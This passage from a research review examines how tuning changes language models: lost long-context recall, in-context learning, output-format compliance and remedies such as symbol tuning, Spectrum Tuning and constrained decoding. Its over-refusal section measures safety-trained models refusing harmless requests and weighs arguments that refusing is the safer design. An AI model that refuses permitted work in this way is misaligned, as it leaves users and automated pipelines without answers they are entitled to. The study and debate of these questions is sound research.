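Reasoning SFT lowered all four scores, while Tulu 3 raised them or left them about the same. In the 9B model, the damage appeared only on very long prompts, so testing only at 32K tokens would have missed it. At that length, reasoning SFT raised the model's recall of numbers from 64.2% to 89.0% and of random strings from 53.0% to 98.2%.

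Short examples can't easily explain this damage, because the reasoning examples could run to 16,384 tokens. Zhou and colleagues blame the structure of the reasoning instead. In a full-attention layer, the model computes a query vector *q* for the current token *t* and a key vector *k* for each earlier token *s*. The score

$$e_{ts}=\frac{q_t\cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where *d* is the length of the vectors, sets how strongly the model draws on token *s*. One weight matrix produces the queries and another the keys, so together they control where the model looks. A third matrix controls what information it takes from there.

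Each step in a worked solution depends mostly on the steps just before it. Training on such text, Zhou and colleagues argue, adjusts the query and key matrices for nearby tokens and lets their long-range settings drift. Their theorem states that the average size *g* of the training signal on the score shrinks exponentially with the distance τ between the two tokens:

$$g(\tau)\le C\,e^{-\tau/W},$$

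where *C* and *W* are constants. If *W* were 100 tokens, the bound would fall by a factor of about 22,000 over a distance of 1,000 tokens.

The published proof doesn't establish this, because it bounds the size of the average signal, while the theorem is about the signal's average size. A signal that is +1 half the time and −1 the other half has an average of zero but an average size of 1. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that the same reasoning applies to ordinary pretraining text, so the theorem alone couldn't explain why reasoning traces do more harm.

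Their measurements are better evidence. The training signal in HypeNet-2B did fall roughly exponentially with distance. In the most affected layer of HypeNet-5B, 25 of the 32 attention heads shifted towards nearer tokens after reasoning SFT.

The researchers then restored the original query and key matrices in the full-attention layers and left the other weights as trained. HypeNet-9B's recall of random strings at 256K rose from 22.8% to 42.6%, and its recall of numbers rose from 9.4% to 19.6%. Its average score on school mathematics fell only from 62.3 to 59.3, so it kept most of what it had learned from the reasoning examples. In HypeNet-2B, restoring the third matrix instead made recall worse in three of four tests. Changes in which tokens the model attends to therefore explain part of the loss, but the 9B model's recall of numbers remained far below its original 67.2%.

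Models with full attention in every layer gave mixed results. At 64K tokens, reasoning SFT barely changed Qwen2.5 7B, but it lowered Qwen2.5 3B's recall of random strings from 99.6% to 90.8%. In Mistral 7B, which was already a tuned model, the same score fell from 81.0% to 4.8%. Restoring the query and key matrices raised it only to 5.4%, so the proposed mechanism probably isn't the main cause in that model. Developers made the HypeNet models by converting ordinary models into hybrids, so the damage may differ in models built as hybrids from the start, such as Qwen 3.5.

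### Prompts with thousands of examples

The Spectrum Suite tests allowed at most 1,024 tokens, too few to show whether tuned models catch up when they see many more examples. HELMET's labelling tasks allow up to 128K tokens, enough for about 5,000 examples if each takes 25 tokens. They also use an unusual format. Each prompt shows short questions or requests with their labels, followed by one more to label. Yen and colleagues replaced the labels, such as "location", with arbitrary numbers so that the model had to learn the mapping from the examples.

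All the models in this table are tuned. The figures are average accuracy over five datasets with between 6 and 151 labels:

| Tuned model | 8K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.3 | 77.9 | 83.9 |
| Mistral Nemo | 68.6 | 80.2 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (1M version) | 70.8 | 57.2 | 47.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B (1M version) | 79.8 | 88.2 | 90.5 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 79.9 | 75.8 | 48.4 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 82.6 | 87.2 | 86.3 |
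| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 74.2 | 56.6 | 28.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.1 | 89.9 | 61.0 |

Some tuned models kept improving as they were given more examples, while others got much worse. Many open models beat the commercial ones at 128K tokens, and Yen and colleagues suggest that heavy instruction tuning may have harmed the commercial models' ability to use the examples. But two versions of GPT-4o, both commercial chat models, were released three months apart and differed by 38 points at that length. The two Qwen models' scores also moved in opposite directions. Heavy tuning therefore doesn't always cause the problem. Nobody outside the companies can check the commercial base models.

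Claude's errors do look like an assistant's habit. It had the best score in the table at 8K, so it could learn the format. Yen and colleagues attribute its low scores mainly to answering questions directly instead of following the instructions, and they report that it often left out the label. For example, if the item to label were "Who wrote Dracula?", the correct output might be "4", but a model with this habit would answer "Bram Stoker".

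Models can also become worse at following output rules stated in words as a prompt grows. HELMET's citation tasks require models to end each sentence with the numbers of the passages that support it. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 36.3 at 8K tokens to 2.9 at 128K, while the August version of GPT-4o stayed near 45. The score combines correct content with good citations, so the drop doesn't only reflect failures to follow the format. Cuconasu and colleagues saw a similar decline on a much smaller scale: Llama 2 Chat gave the required "NO-RES" response less often as they added passages.

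HELMET's numbered labels don't contradict anything the model has learned, so they are more like "foo" and "bar" than swapped labels. A more direct test of in-context steerability would give a model's base and tuned versions the same swapped labels, in prompts of 1,000 and 100,000 tokens. This would show whether thousands of examples can overcome a reliance on word meaning like the one tuning strengthened in Flan-PaLM.

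## Does safety training make models refuse harmless requests?

Safety training can make models refuse harmless requests. In controlled experiments from 2026, common safety training methods led models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to refuse between a tenth and two thirds of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Other methods kept most of the protection in the same models with far fewer of these refusals.

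A refusal is also a format failure, because the model returns an apology when the task calls for a label or a table. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 tuned open-weight models on tasks such as rating a text's offensiveness from 0 to 5. Llama 2 13B refused 87.4% of the offensiveness prompts, so at most 12.6% of its responses on that task followed the required format. Refusals like these are contrary to the general tendency, seen in the *Nature* study, for tuned models to leave fewer questions unanswered than base models do.

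### Measuring over-refusal

XSTest, the first test designed for over-refusal, has 250 handwritten harmless prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. A typical harmless prompt is "How can I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program. OR-Bench has about 80,000 prompts written by language models in ten categories, such as violence and privacy. About 1,300 of these form a hard subset. A judge model sorts the responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and both kinds of refusal count.

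An over-refusal rate is hard to interpret without the refusal rate on harmful requests, because a model that answers everything never over-refuses. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model trained to give one fixed refusal refused only 9.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, but it also refused only 76.0% of the unsafe ones.

The rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, describe a model that apologised for having no body when asked how to shoot a goal in football, then gave some tips. Their strict judge counts such half-answers as refusals. On one set of responses to XSTest's harmless prompts, the model's compliance rate was 71% according to this judge, 81% according to a more lenient one, and 74% according to human readers.

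Some refusals in commercial services come from a separate filter rather than the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such a filter blocked 17.4% of OR-Bench's hard prompts before Claude Opus 5 could finish a response, and that the model itself refused another 6.2%. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found no such blocking for open-weight models from Meta, Mistral and Qwen, so their refusals are better evidence about tuning.

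### Refusals before any tuning

Some base models already refuse harmful requests. In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful instructions to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, with markers showing where an assistant's reply should begin. They counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". The base models refused 48% of the instructions on average, while their chat versions refused 90%. LLaMA 1 refused about half. An older base model, Pythia 12B, refused 13%.

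This is reasonable behaviour for a text predictor, because a refusal is a likely next line when the prompt shows an assistant being asked to help with a crime. When the researchers also told Pythia that the assistant was helpful, detailed and polite, it refused every harmful request, although many of the refusals were claims that it didn't understand or didn't know how. Tuning therefore strengthened an existing tendency to refuse.

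Recent pretraining text contains a lot of chatbot output, which could explain the refusals of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 but can't easily explain those of LLaMA 1 and Pythia, whose training text predates ChatGPT. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations, so tuning may have changed how that model refused as well as how often.

### How the wording of safety examples matters

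Kim and Kim started from four base models, which let them control all the safety training themselves. They applied SFT on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests with safe responses. Most safe responses in the original data had two parts, a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a reason (the act is illegal, or someone could get hurt). The researchers trained each model on both parts, on the refusal alone, or on the reason alone. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, from a test called AdvBench, and then the percentage of XSTest's harmless requests refused:

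| Base model | Refusal and reason | Refusal only | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 / 61 | 97 / 52 | 98 / 29 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 99 / 51 | 95 / 44 | 96 / 25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99 / 56 | 99 / 50 | 100 / 32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98 / 63 | 99 / 69 | 97 / 35 |

Removing the stock refusal from the training responses roughly halved the refusals of harmless requests, with little loss of safety. A model trained only on reasons still responds to a request for help blowing up a house by explaining that it's dangerous, but it will explain how to blow up a balloon. On a second set of harmful requests, the Llama model trained only on reasons complied 6% of the time, compared with 2% for the one trained on both the stock refusal and the reasons.

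Models seem to refuse harmless requests partly because their safety examples repeat the same wording. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, the Llama model's refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 29% to 56%, even though the phrase isn't a refusal. Using 15 different refusals instead of one lowered the rate from 61% to 45%. If every safety example opens the same way, a model can learn to produce that opening whenever a prompt contains a word like "kill", regardless of what the person wants.

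The researchers then tested this more directly by adding the stock refusal only to training examples that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model's compliance with harmless "shoot" requests fell from 88% to 72%, while training on any of the other four words left it at 88% or more. The result for "money" was less clear, because compliance with harmless "money" requests fell from 60% to 42% even when the refusals were attached to other words. Each word had only 50 test requests, so some of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

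Training on more refusal-only examples made the Llama model refuse more harmless prompts. It refused 84% of them after training on 2,048 such examples instead of 256, compared with 30% after training on 2,048 reason-only examples. Model size mattered much less. Llama 3.1 70B refused 50% after training on refusals with reasons, and 25% after training on reasons alone.

Adding harmless look-alikes with proper answers to the training data might seem an obvious fix, but Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, show why refusals can persist. Take one harmless prompt. Let *g*_refuse and *g*_answer be the gradients of the training loss for refusing it and for answering it, and let *ḡ* be the combined gradient from the harmful examples. One training step of size η on the harmful examples changes the log odds of refusing the harmless prompt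 by about

$$\eta\,\bar g\cdot(g_{\text{refuse}}-g_{\text{answer}}).$$

The change is positive whenever *ḡ* overlaps more with *g*_refuse than with *g*_answer. The researchers found this pattern for look-alike prompts in Llama 2 7B Chat. They also found that the gradients of different harmful examples pointed in similar directions, so their effects add up. Correct answers to the look-alikes have to outweigh this combined effect. The formula is general, but the main gradient measurements come from a single model that had already been safety-trained.

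### Preference tuning in eight families

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, followed eight base models through SFT on ordinary instructions and then preference tuning on pairs of safe and unsafe responses. They compared DPO with several alternatives, including their own method, Suan. These are averages over the eight models. The first three columns are percentages, and a judge model scored answer quality from 1 to 5 on ordinary requests:

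| Stage | Unsafe responses to harmful requests (AdvBench) | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | Harmless requests refused (OR-Bench, hard) | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30.4 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| SFT | 42.6 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 5.6 | 25.3 | 31.7 | 3.9 |
| SFT, then Suan | 11.2 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

SFT on ordinary instructions made the models more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests. The safety stage produced the over-refusal, and DPO increased it in all eight models. The base models' figures need some care because an off-topic response is neither unsafe nor a refusal.

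The refusal rate also depended on the pretrained model. After DPO on the same data, Gemma 2 refused 11.1% of OR-Bench's hard prompts and Mistral NeMo refused 45.4%.

Suan's updates shrink much sooner than DPO's, which at β = 0.1 fade only after a gain of about 30 units of log probability. Suan multiplies each update by σ(−*m* − τ), where *m* is the preferred response's log probability minus the rejected one's and τ is 1, so the factor falls to 0.05 by the time *m* reaches 2. A separate term keeps the probabilities of both responses near their starting values.

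The comparison favours Suan because Cherednichenko and Klypa chose Suan's settings partly based on its XSTest results but used published defaults for DPO. Better settings might have reduced DPO's over-refusal.

Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B show how the trade-off works. Suppose a service receives 100 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones that sound dangerous, and that the AdvBench and OR-Bench rates apply to them:

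| Training | Unsafe responses | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52 | 10 |
| SFT, then Suan | 9 | 18 |
| SFT, then DPO | 3 | 150 |

Moving from SFT to Suan prevents 43 unsafe responses and adds about 8 refusals, which is worthwhile by almost any standard. Moving from Suan to DPO prevents 5 or 6 more unsafe responses but adds about 130 refusals. DPO is better than Suan only if one unsafe response does more harm than about 24 wrongful refusals. With 50 dangerous-sounding requests instead of 500, that threshold would fall to between 2 and 3, so the right amount of caution depends on who uses the model as well as on how it behaves.

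### Differences between released models

Released models of similar size make very different choices. Kim and Kim also tested the official tuned versions of their four models, and found these refusal rates, in per cent:

| Tuned model | Harmful requests (AdvBench) | Harmless requests (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 31 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93 | 15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97 | 24 |

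The models rank in the same order in both columns. Mistral's low over-refusal rate mostly reflects how rarely it refuses anything. Every official version also refused fewer harmless requests than any version Kim and Kim trained from the same base model, so the developers' training evidently includes something that the small experiments lacked. The developers haven't published enough about their safety data to show what it is.

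Refusal rates also change between generations of similarly sized models. On the offensiveness task, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues recorded refusal rates of 76.5% for Llama 2 7B, 23.5% for Llama 3 8B and 6.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. The rate for Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model fell from 17.3% in version 1.5 to zero in version 2.5. Gemma's rate rose from 0.2% in the first 7B model to 13.2% in Gemma 2 9B. Most of these prompts asked how a person of a given race, religion, gender or disability would rate the text. Without such a persona, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 32B refused almost nothing, but Llama 2 13B still refused about 75% of the time.

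Larger models don't consistently refuse more or less often than smaller ones, so size is unlikely to be the main cause of the differences between models. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) asked models to describe images of written text, some of which contained harmful instructions. Llama 3.2's refusal rate on the harmful images rose from 7.0% at 11 billion parameters to 35.7% at 90 billion, while Qwen2.5-VL's fell from 20.9% at 7 billion to 7.6% at 72 billion. Developers' policies are a more likely explanation. In the baseline test of *RefusalBench* (2026), a set of biology prompts running from harmless to dangerous, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of prompts, and two large open-weight models, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1, refused less than 1%. Claude refused 91.7% of the harmless prompts, while the other two refused almost none of the dangerous ones.

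The trade-off was still visible in late 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection with 501 billion parameters, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests but complies with only 81.5% of harmless ones. However, Reflection's test may well be harder than XSTest.

### Do unusual formats cause refusals?

No published test seems to compare how often base and tuned models refuse the same harmless task in an ordinary and an unusual format. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues came closest by varying how strictly the prompt specified the answer. Some prompts left the response open, some asked for only a label, and some added that the model had to pick one of the options.

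The researchers conclude that models refuse more when the response is open. Their numbers support this for some models. Qwen 1.5 32B refused 52.0% of the open offensiveness prompts, and since its average over all three kinds was 17.3%, it must have refused almost none of the others. But Llama 2 7B refused 60.9% of the open prompts and averaged 76.5%. If the three kinds were equally common, as the design intended, it refused about

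$$\frac{3\times 76.5-60.9}{2}\approx 84\%$$

of the prompts that demanded a label. Llama 2 13B shows the same reversal. A strict output rule therefore seems to have prevented refusals in one family and provoked them in another.

The scoring may also have inflated the refusal figures for open prompts. The researchers used a program that counted any response beginning with "No," as a refusal, but some prompts were questions of the form "Would a Muslim person classify this as…?", and a real answer to those could also begin with "No,". In their overall analysis, the wording of the prompt mattered less than the model, the task or the persona.

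Other results suggest an effect but don't isolate it. Llama 4 Scout refused to describe 12.7% of the DUAL-Bench images whose text was harmless, but Ren and colleagues didn't test it on the same text in an ordinary message. On the biology prompts, one change of framing raised Mistral Large 3's refusal rate from about zero to 35.6%, but that figure covers both harmless and harmful prompts.

Unusual formats could plausibly make safety-trained models refuse more harmless requests, because these formats often leave out the context that shows a request is harmless. For example, a forum moderator might give a model a bare list of insults to sort by type, without explaining why. The list contains many alarming words, so a model that has learned to refuse when it sees such words would do badly on the task. This is still a guess, because nobody has measured the effect.

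### How much over-refusal is acceptable?

Some over-refusal can be defended on the grounds that wrongly refusing a request usually does less harm than wrongly answering one. A user who is wrongly refused can rephrase the request or look elsewhere, but nobody can take back working instructions for a weapon. The line between harmless and harmful requests is also less clear than it appears in the tests. OR-Bench includes a prompt for the steps to create a "harmless virtual virus" for education, which a cautious developer might reasonably want a model to decline. Open-weight models may also run without any outside filter, so the model's own refusal can be the only safeguard until somebody retrains the model.

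However, much over-refusal does not make models safer. Kim and Kim trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on stock refusals with reasons and another on the reasons alone. Both refused 98% of AdvBench's harmful requests, but the version trained with stock refusals refused twice as many harmless ones. A user in conversation can rephrase a refused request, but a program processing 50,000 texts overnight usually can't, and it may record the refusal as a missing value.

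Those missing values are spread unevenly across demographic groups. Across models and tasks, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found an average refusal rate of 14.7% for prompts about how a Black person would judge a text and 4.2% for those about an able-bodied person. A researcher who dropped the refusals would lose more than three times as many answers for the first group as for the second.

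## What restores the lost flexibility, and at what cost?

Several remedies restore part of the flexibility that tuning removes, but each has a drawback. Developers can change the tuning itself or train the model further on unfamiliar tasks, while users can change the prompt or restrict the output. Models trained with Spectrum Tuning, the most thorough remedy, match or beat base models at predicting varied answers but are about as weak at conversation. One of the least demanding remedies is to mix the weights of a base model and its tuned version, which improved few-shot scores but often made the model a worse assistant.

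### Limiting the loss during tuning

In 2022, OpenAI's researchers reduced InstructGPT's alignment tax by continuing to train the model on ordinary text during reinforcement learning. The training maximised

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\ln\pi(z)\big].$$

The first two terms are the usual reward and penalty. The third, with weight γ, is the pretraining objective applied to documents *z*. The penalty limits change only on the prompts used in reinforcement learning, while the third term trains the model directly to predict ordinary documents.

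The extra term reduced the performance losses on all the public datasets. The model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on SQuAD, DROP and translation. Raising β instead worked less well, because the reward fell significantly and the SQuAD and DROP scores never fully recovered. The whole reinforcement learning run, including the extra text, used less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

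Later work suggests that forgetting also depends on where the training responses come from. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning across several tasks and model families, and found that reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting, mainly because it trains on responses the model has just written. The KL penalty mattered less. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports a similar result for models that handle both images and text. Mixing two styles of example into SFT did little to prevent forgetting, while SFT on model-generated responses from reinforcement learning worked far better. Training on a model's own responses can't help with a format the model never produces, as with the JSON rule that reinforcement learning failed to teach.

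Some of the measured forgetting may also be easy to undo, because the model still has the knowledge but fails to apply it. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models learn new skills without losing old ones, describes evidence for this. Freezing the model's lowest layers during tuning largely prevented this failure.

### Choosing the preference pairs

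Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, tried to reduce forgetting by discarding risky training pairs. They applied DPO to the tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using about 44,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for helpfulness. They gave each pair a risk score based on three features:

- how far apart the two responses are in average probability per token under the starting model
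- how much the responses differ in length
- how closely the pair's vocabulary resembles that of general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

The first two features predicted forgetting, and the third predicted how little the model would learn from the pair. Length matters because of the margin *h* in the DPO loss, which splits into two parts:

$$h=\bar r\,\Delta\ell+(\bar r^{+}-\bar r^{-})\,\bar\ell.$$

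Here *r̄*⁺ and *r̄*⁻ are the average changes in log probability per token for the preferred and rejected responses, *r̄* is the mean of the two, *ℓ̄* is the mean length and Δ*ℓ* is the difference in length. Suppose the preferred response has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training has raised the log probability of every token in both by 0.01. The margin is then 2, all of it due to the difference in length rather than quality.

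Kim and colleagues then trained on the 5% of pairs with the lowest combined risk. In the table, "general" is the average of five tests, one of which is IFEval, and "preference" is the share of new pairs on which the model gave the preferred response the higher probability:

| Training pairs | Llama, general | Llama, IFEval | Llama, preference | Qwen, general | Qwen, IFEval | Qwen, preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
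| None | 76.9 | 80.6 | 61.6 | 81.5 | 76.4 | 62.8 |
| All | 71.5 | 70.7 | 65.4 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 66.2 |
| Random 5% | 74.8 | 80.2 | 64.8 | 80.4 | 74.3 | 64.8 |
| Selected 5% | 76.0 | 78.5 | 66.3 | 81.1 | 74.4 | 66.2 |

Training on every pair lowered Llama's IFEval score by 10 points. Training only on selected pairs prevented most of that loss, but training on a random 5% of them prevented even more, so format compliance seems to be protected mainly by training less. Selection did help the model learn more about people's preferences from the same number of pairs, with less damage to its general abilities. It adds little computation, at most one pass of the starting model over each pair. Because both models were already tuned, the experiment doesn't show whether selection would protect what a base model can do.

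### Symbol tuning

Flan-PaLM could often complete its tuning tasks without using the examples in the prompt, because the labels were ordinary words. Symbol tuning makes that impossible by removing the instructions and replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained Flan-PaLM further in this way on 22 classification datasets. Each prompt contained 2 to 10 examples of each class, and the symbols came from a pool of about 30,000 numbers, letter strings and words. One prompt might label good film reviews "832" and bad ones "lamp", and the next might use a different pair.

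They tested the models on 11 other datasets, using symbols that had not appeared in training. They also swapped ordinary labels on the six datasets with two labels. This time they swapped the answer key as well, so a higher score means the model followed the examples more. Each cell gives accuracy before and after symbol tuning, in per cent:

| Model | Ordinary labels, with instruction | Arbitrary labels, no instruction | Swapped labels |
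|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 63.9 → 57.6 | 44.2 → 52.8 | 26.5 → 53.0 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 74.3 → 75.5 | 50.5 → 60.3 | 23.8 → 57.5 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 82.2 → 84.4 | 58.1 → 63.6 | 20.7 → 54.7 |

Symbol tuning greatly improved scores on swapped labels. Extra training alone doesn't explain the gain, because the same number of additional steps on ordinary instruction data left scores between 19% and 27%. Guessing gives 50%, so judging by their average, the symbol-tuned models mostly stopped following the usual meanings without reliably adopting the new ones, though they clearly followed the swap on some datasets. Their average matched or exceeded that of the original PaLM base models, so symbol tuning restored roughly what instruction tuning had removed.

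After symbol tuning, the smallest model scored 6 points lower on tasks with ordinary labels. The larger models scored slightly higher on those tasks, and their scores on two standard benchmarks changed by no more than about a point. Symbol tuning also raised scores on puzzles about transforming lists of numbers, by 18 points for the 8B model, although the training data contained no such puzzles. Tuning the 8B model took about an hour on 64 of Google's chips, and tuning the largest model took six hours on 512 chips.

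A developer could mix symbol data into ordinary tuning, but the right amount depends on the goal. Making symbol data about 16% of the mix was enough to improve performance on arbitrary labels, while performance on swapped labels kept improving as the percentage increased. Wei and colleagues tested classification, puzzles and exam-style questions, so the effect on conversation is unknown.

### Spectrum Tuning

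Symbol tuning still trains the model to find one right label. Spectrum Tuning, the method that Sorensen and colleagues developed alongside the Spectrum Suite, trains it to predict a whole range of possible answers. It starts from a base model and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a task, such as flips of one biased coin or one person's survey answers, and shuffle its examples.
2. Write out the task's description and then the examples, each with an output and, where the task has one, an input. In one sequence out of five, leave out the description.
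3. Calculate the loss on the output tokens only, including the marker that ends each output. If there is no description, skip the first output, because the model has nothing to predict it from.
4. Update the weights and move on, stopping after one pass through the data.

To predict the first output well, the model must spread its probability over every output that fits the description. For later outputs, it must also learn from the earlier ones. If the coins in the training data are equally likely to have any bias, the best estimate of the chance of heads after six heads in eight flips is (6 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 70%. A model that gives heads a 99% probability gets a large loss whenever the coin lands tails, so training moves that probability towards 70%.

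The researchers tested Spectrum tuning on five new fixed-choice tasks in each of three model families. The tuned models had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of the 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Their accuracy tied with the base models' in 10 comparisons, improved in three and declined in two. Llama's accuracy at predicting people's flight choices fell the most, from 42.0% to 33.4%. A later run with a smaller batch size reached 40.9%, so that drop may reflect poorly chosen settings.

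The method's advantage over the base models was largest when the prompt had no examples. On 22 tasks with many valid answers, Sorensen and colleagues drew 100 responses per prompt and counted the distinct valid answers. With only a description, the spectrum-tuned models averaged 37, the ordinary tuned models 12 and the base models 6. Adding three examples raised the averages to 49, 21 and 44. Three examples therefore gave the base models most of the benefit without additional training.

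The same training also worked on models that had already been tuned. Starting from the ordinary tuned versions, it brought their average loss on the fixed-choice tasks to within 8% of the standard spectrum-tuned models. Before that training, their loss had been more than two and a half times as high. This kind of damage is evidently reversible, but Sorensen and colleagues published chat scores only for the models they trained from a base:

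| Model | AlpacaEval: base | AlpacaEval: spectrum | AlpacaEval: tuned | IFEval: base | IFEval: spectrum | IFEval: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 6.9 | 5.9 | 53.8 | 43.6 | 40.7 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 33.5 | 30.4 | 63.1 | 72.6 | 71.2 | 87.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6 | 3.6 | 24.6 | 29.6 | 37.7 | 79.3 |

Spectrum-tuned models keep roughly the base model's chat ability, which is far below that of an ordinary tuned model. A few example conversations can make them respond like an assistant, but they often fail to follow instructions such as "in five words". They also have no safety training, so they try to produce whatever the description specifies. Training took 16 to 30 hours on four GPUs, so it is practical to train a second model for surveys, simulations or varied writing and keep the ordinary assistant for everything else.

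### Varying the prompt layout

Users who can't retrain a model can still reduce its sensitivity to punctuation and spacing. Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, compared ways of doing this on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters. The baseline was a prompt with two solved examples. For each method, they measured accuracy and the spread between the best and worst of ten layouts:

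| Method | Procedure | Models with a smaller spread | Accuracy compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Corrects for labels the model favours across a batch | 6 of 8 | Higher in all 8 |
| Template ensemble | Averages the probabilities from several layouts | 4 of 8 | Lower |
| Fine-tuning on varied layouts | Trains a small set of added weights | 1 of 8 | Much higher |

Batch calibration looks like the best choice, since it needs no training and almost no extra computation. It gives each label *y* the score

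$$\ln p(y\mid x)-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\ln p(y\mid x_i),$$

where *x* is the current prompt and the sum covers all *B* prompts in the batch. Suppose a model gives a film review a 70% chance of being positive and 30% of being negative, while its typical figures across the batch are 80% and 20%. Calibration then labels the review negative, because 30% is high for that label. This is sensible if the layout is what makes the model favour "positive", but not if most of the reviews really are positive.

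Seleznyov and colleagues tested this weakness by making one label correct for 90% of the items. Every method did worse, but batch calibration declined most, and its average rank fell below that of the plain prompt. Fine-tuning reduced accuracy to below the baseline when the training examples came from another dataset.

Accuracy was also always more stable across layouts when the researchers ranked the permitted labels by probability instead of having the model write one out. For Gemma 2 9B, ranking raised typical accuracy from 55% to 66% and cut the standard deviation across layouts from 16 percentage points to 1.5.

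Many commercial services don't provide the probabilities these methods need, so the researchers ran GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 with several layouts and took the most common answer. On ten tasks, this reduced the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, with almost no change in accuracy. This method requires one model call for every layout.

### Constraining the output

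If a program can check a format rule while the model is writing, it can often enforce the rule too. In constrained decoding, the program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

$$q(w)=\frac{p(w)}{Z}\quad\text{for allowed tokens},\qquad Z=\sum_{\text{allowed }w}p(w).$$

Suppose the set of rules, called a grammar, allows only one uppercase word in reply to a question about Australia's capital. The model can no longer add a polite sentence, but it can still write "SYDNEY" instead of "CANBERRA". *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this kind of failure "wrong answer, valid schema" (a schema specifies an output's fields and data types).

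The grammar distorts the model's choices more when *Z*, the probability the model originally gave to allowed tokens, is small (*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, 2026). At each step, the KL divergence from the model's original probabilities is −ln *Z*, which is about 0.1 when *Z* is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%. Over a long output, these distortions can lead the model to an answer it would otherwise have been unlikely to give.

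Enforcing JSON output lowers accuracy much more in some models than in others. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) separated the effect of asking for JSON from the effect of enforcing it. Asking changed accuracy by no more than 6 points in either direction. Enforcing it then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Constraints can also raise scores. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026), models produced JSON for a given schema best when the grammar encoded that exact schema, less well with a general JSON grammar, and worst with no constraint. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) found a consistent benefit when the prompt, the grammar and the scoring all required the same format. But models that had to reason inside JSON could do worse than models that reasoned freely, so a grammar is most useful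 when it applies only to the final answer.

One way to arrange this is to have the model write an unrestricted draft, then produce the constrained answer with the draft in its prompt. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, this raised the share of school mathematics answers that were both correct and valid from 15.2% to 39.0% for a model with 1 billion parameters, but the model had to generate text twice. The method guarantees valid JSON, so the remaining 61% of answers were correctly formatted but wrong.

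A grammar can also hide refusals and uncertainty. If it allows only the labels "offensive" and "harmless", a model that would have refused must pick one, and the result looks like an ordinary judgement. Adding a label such as "NO-RES" avoids this. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scores the values in each field separately from compliance with the schema, so wrong answers in valid output still count against a model.

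### Which remedy to try first

The best starting point depends on what is unusual about the format:

| Unusual feature | Try first | Compare with | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples contradict expectations | Base model with 30 or more examples | Tuned model with the same examples and a sentence stating the new rule | Share of answers that follow the examples |
| Half a document to continue | Base model on plain text | Tuned model that repeats the document before continuing it | Blind choice of the better continuation |
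| Odd output rule | Tuned model with constrained output, after free reasoning | Tuned model with examples of the required form | Form and content separately |
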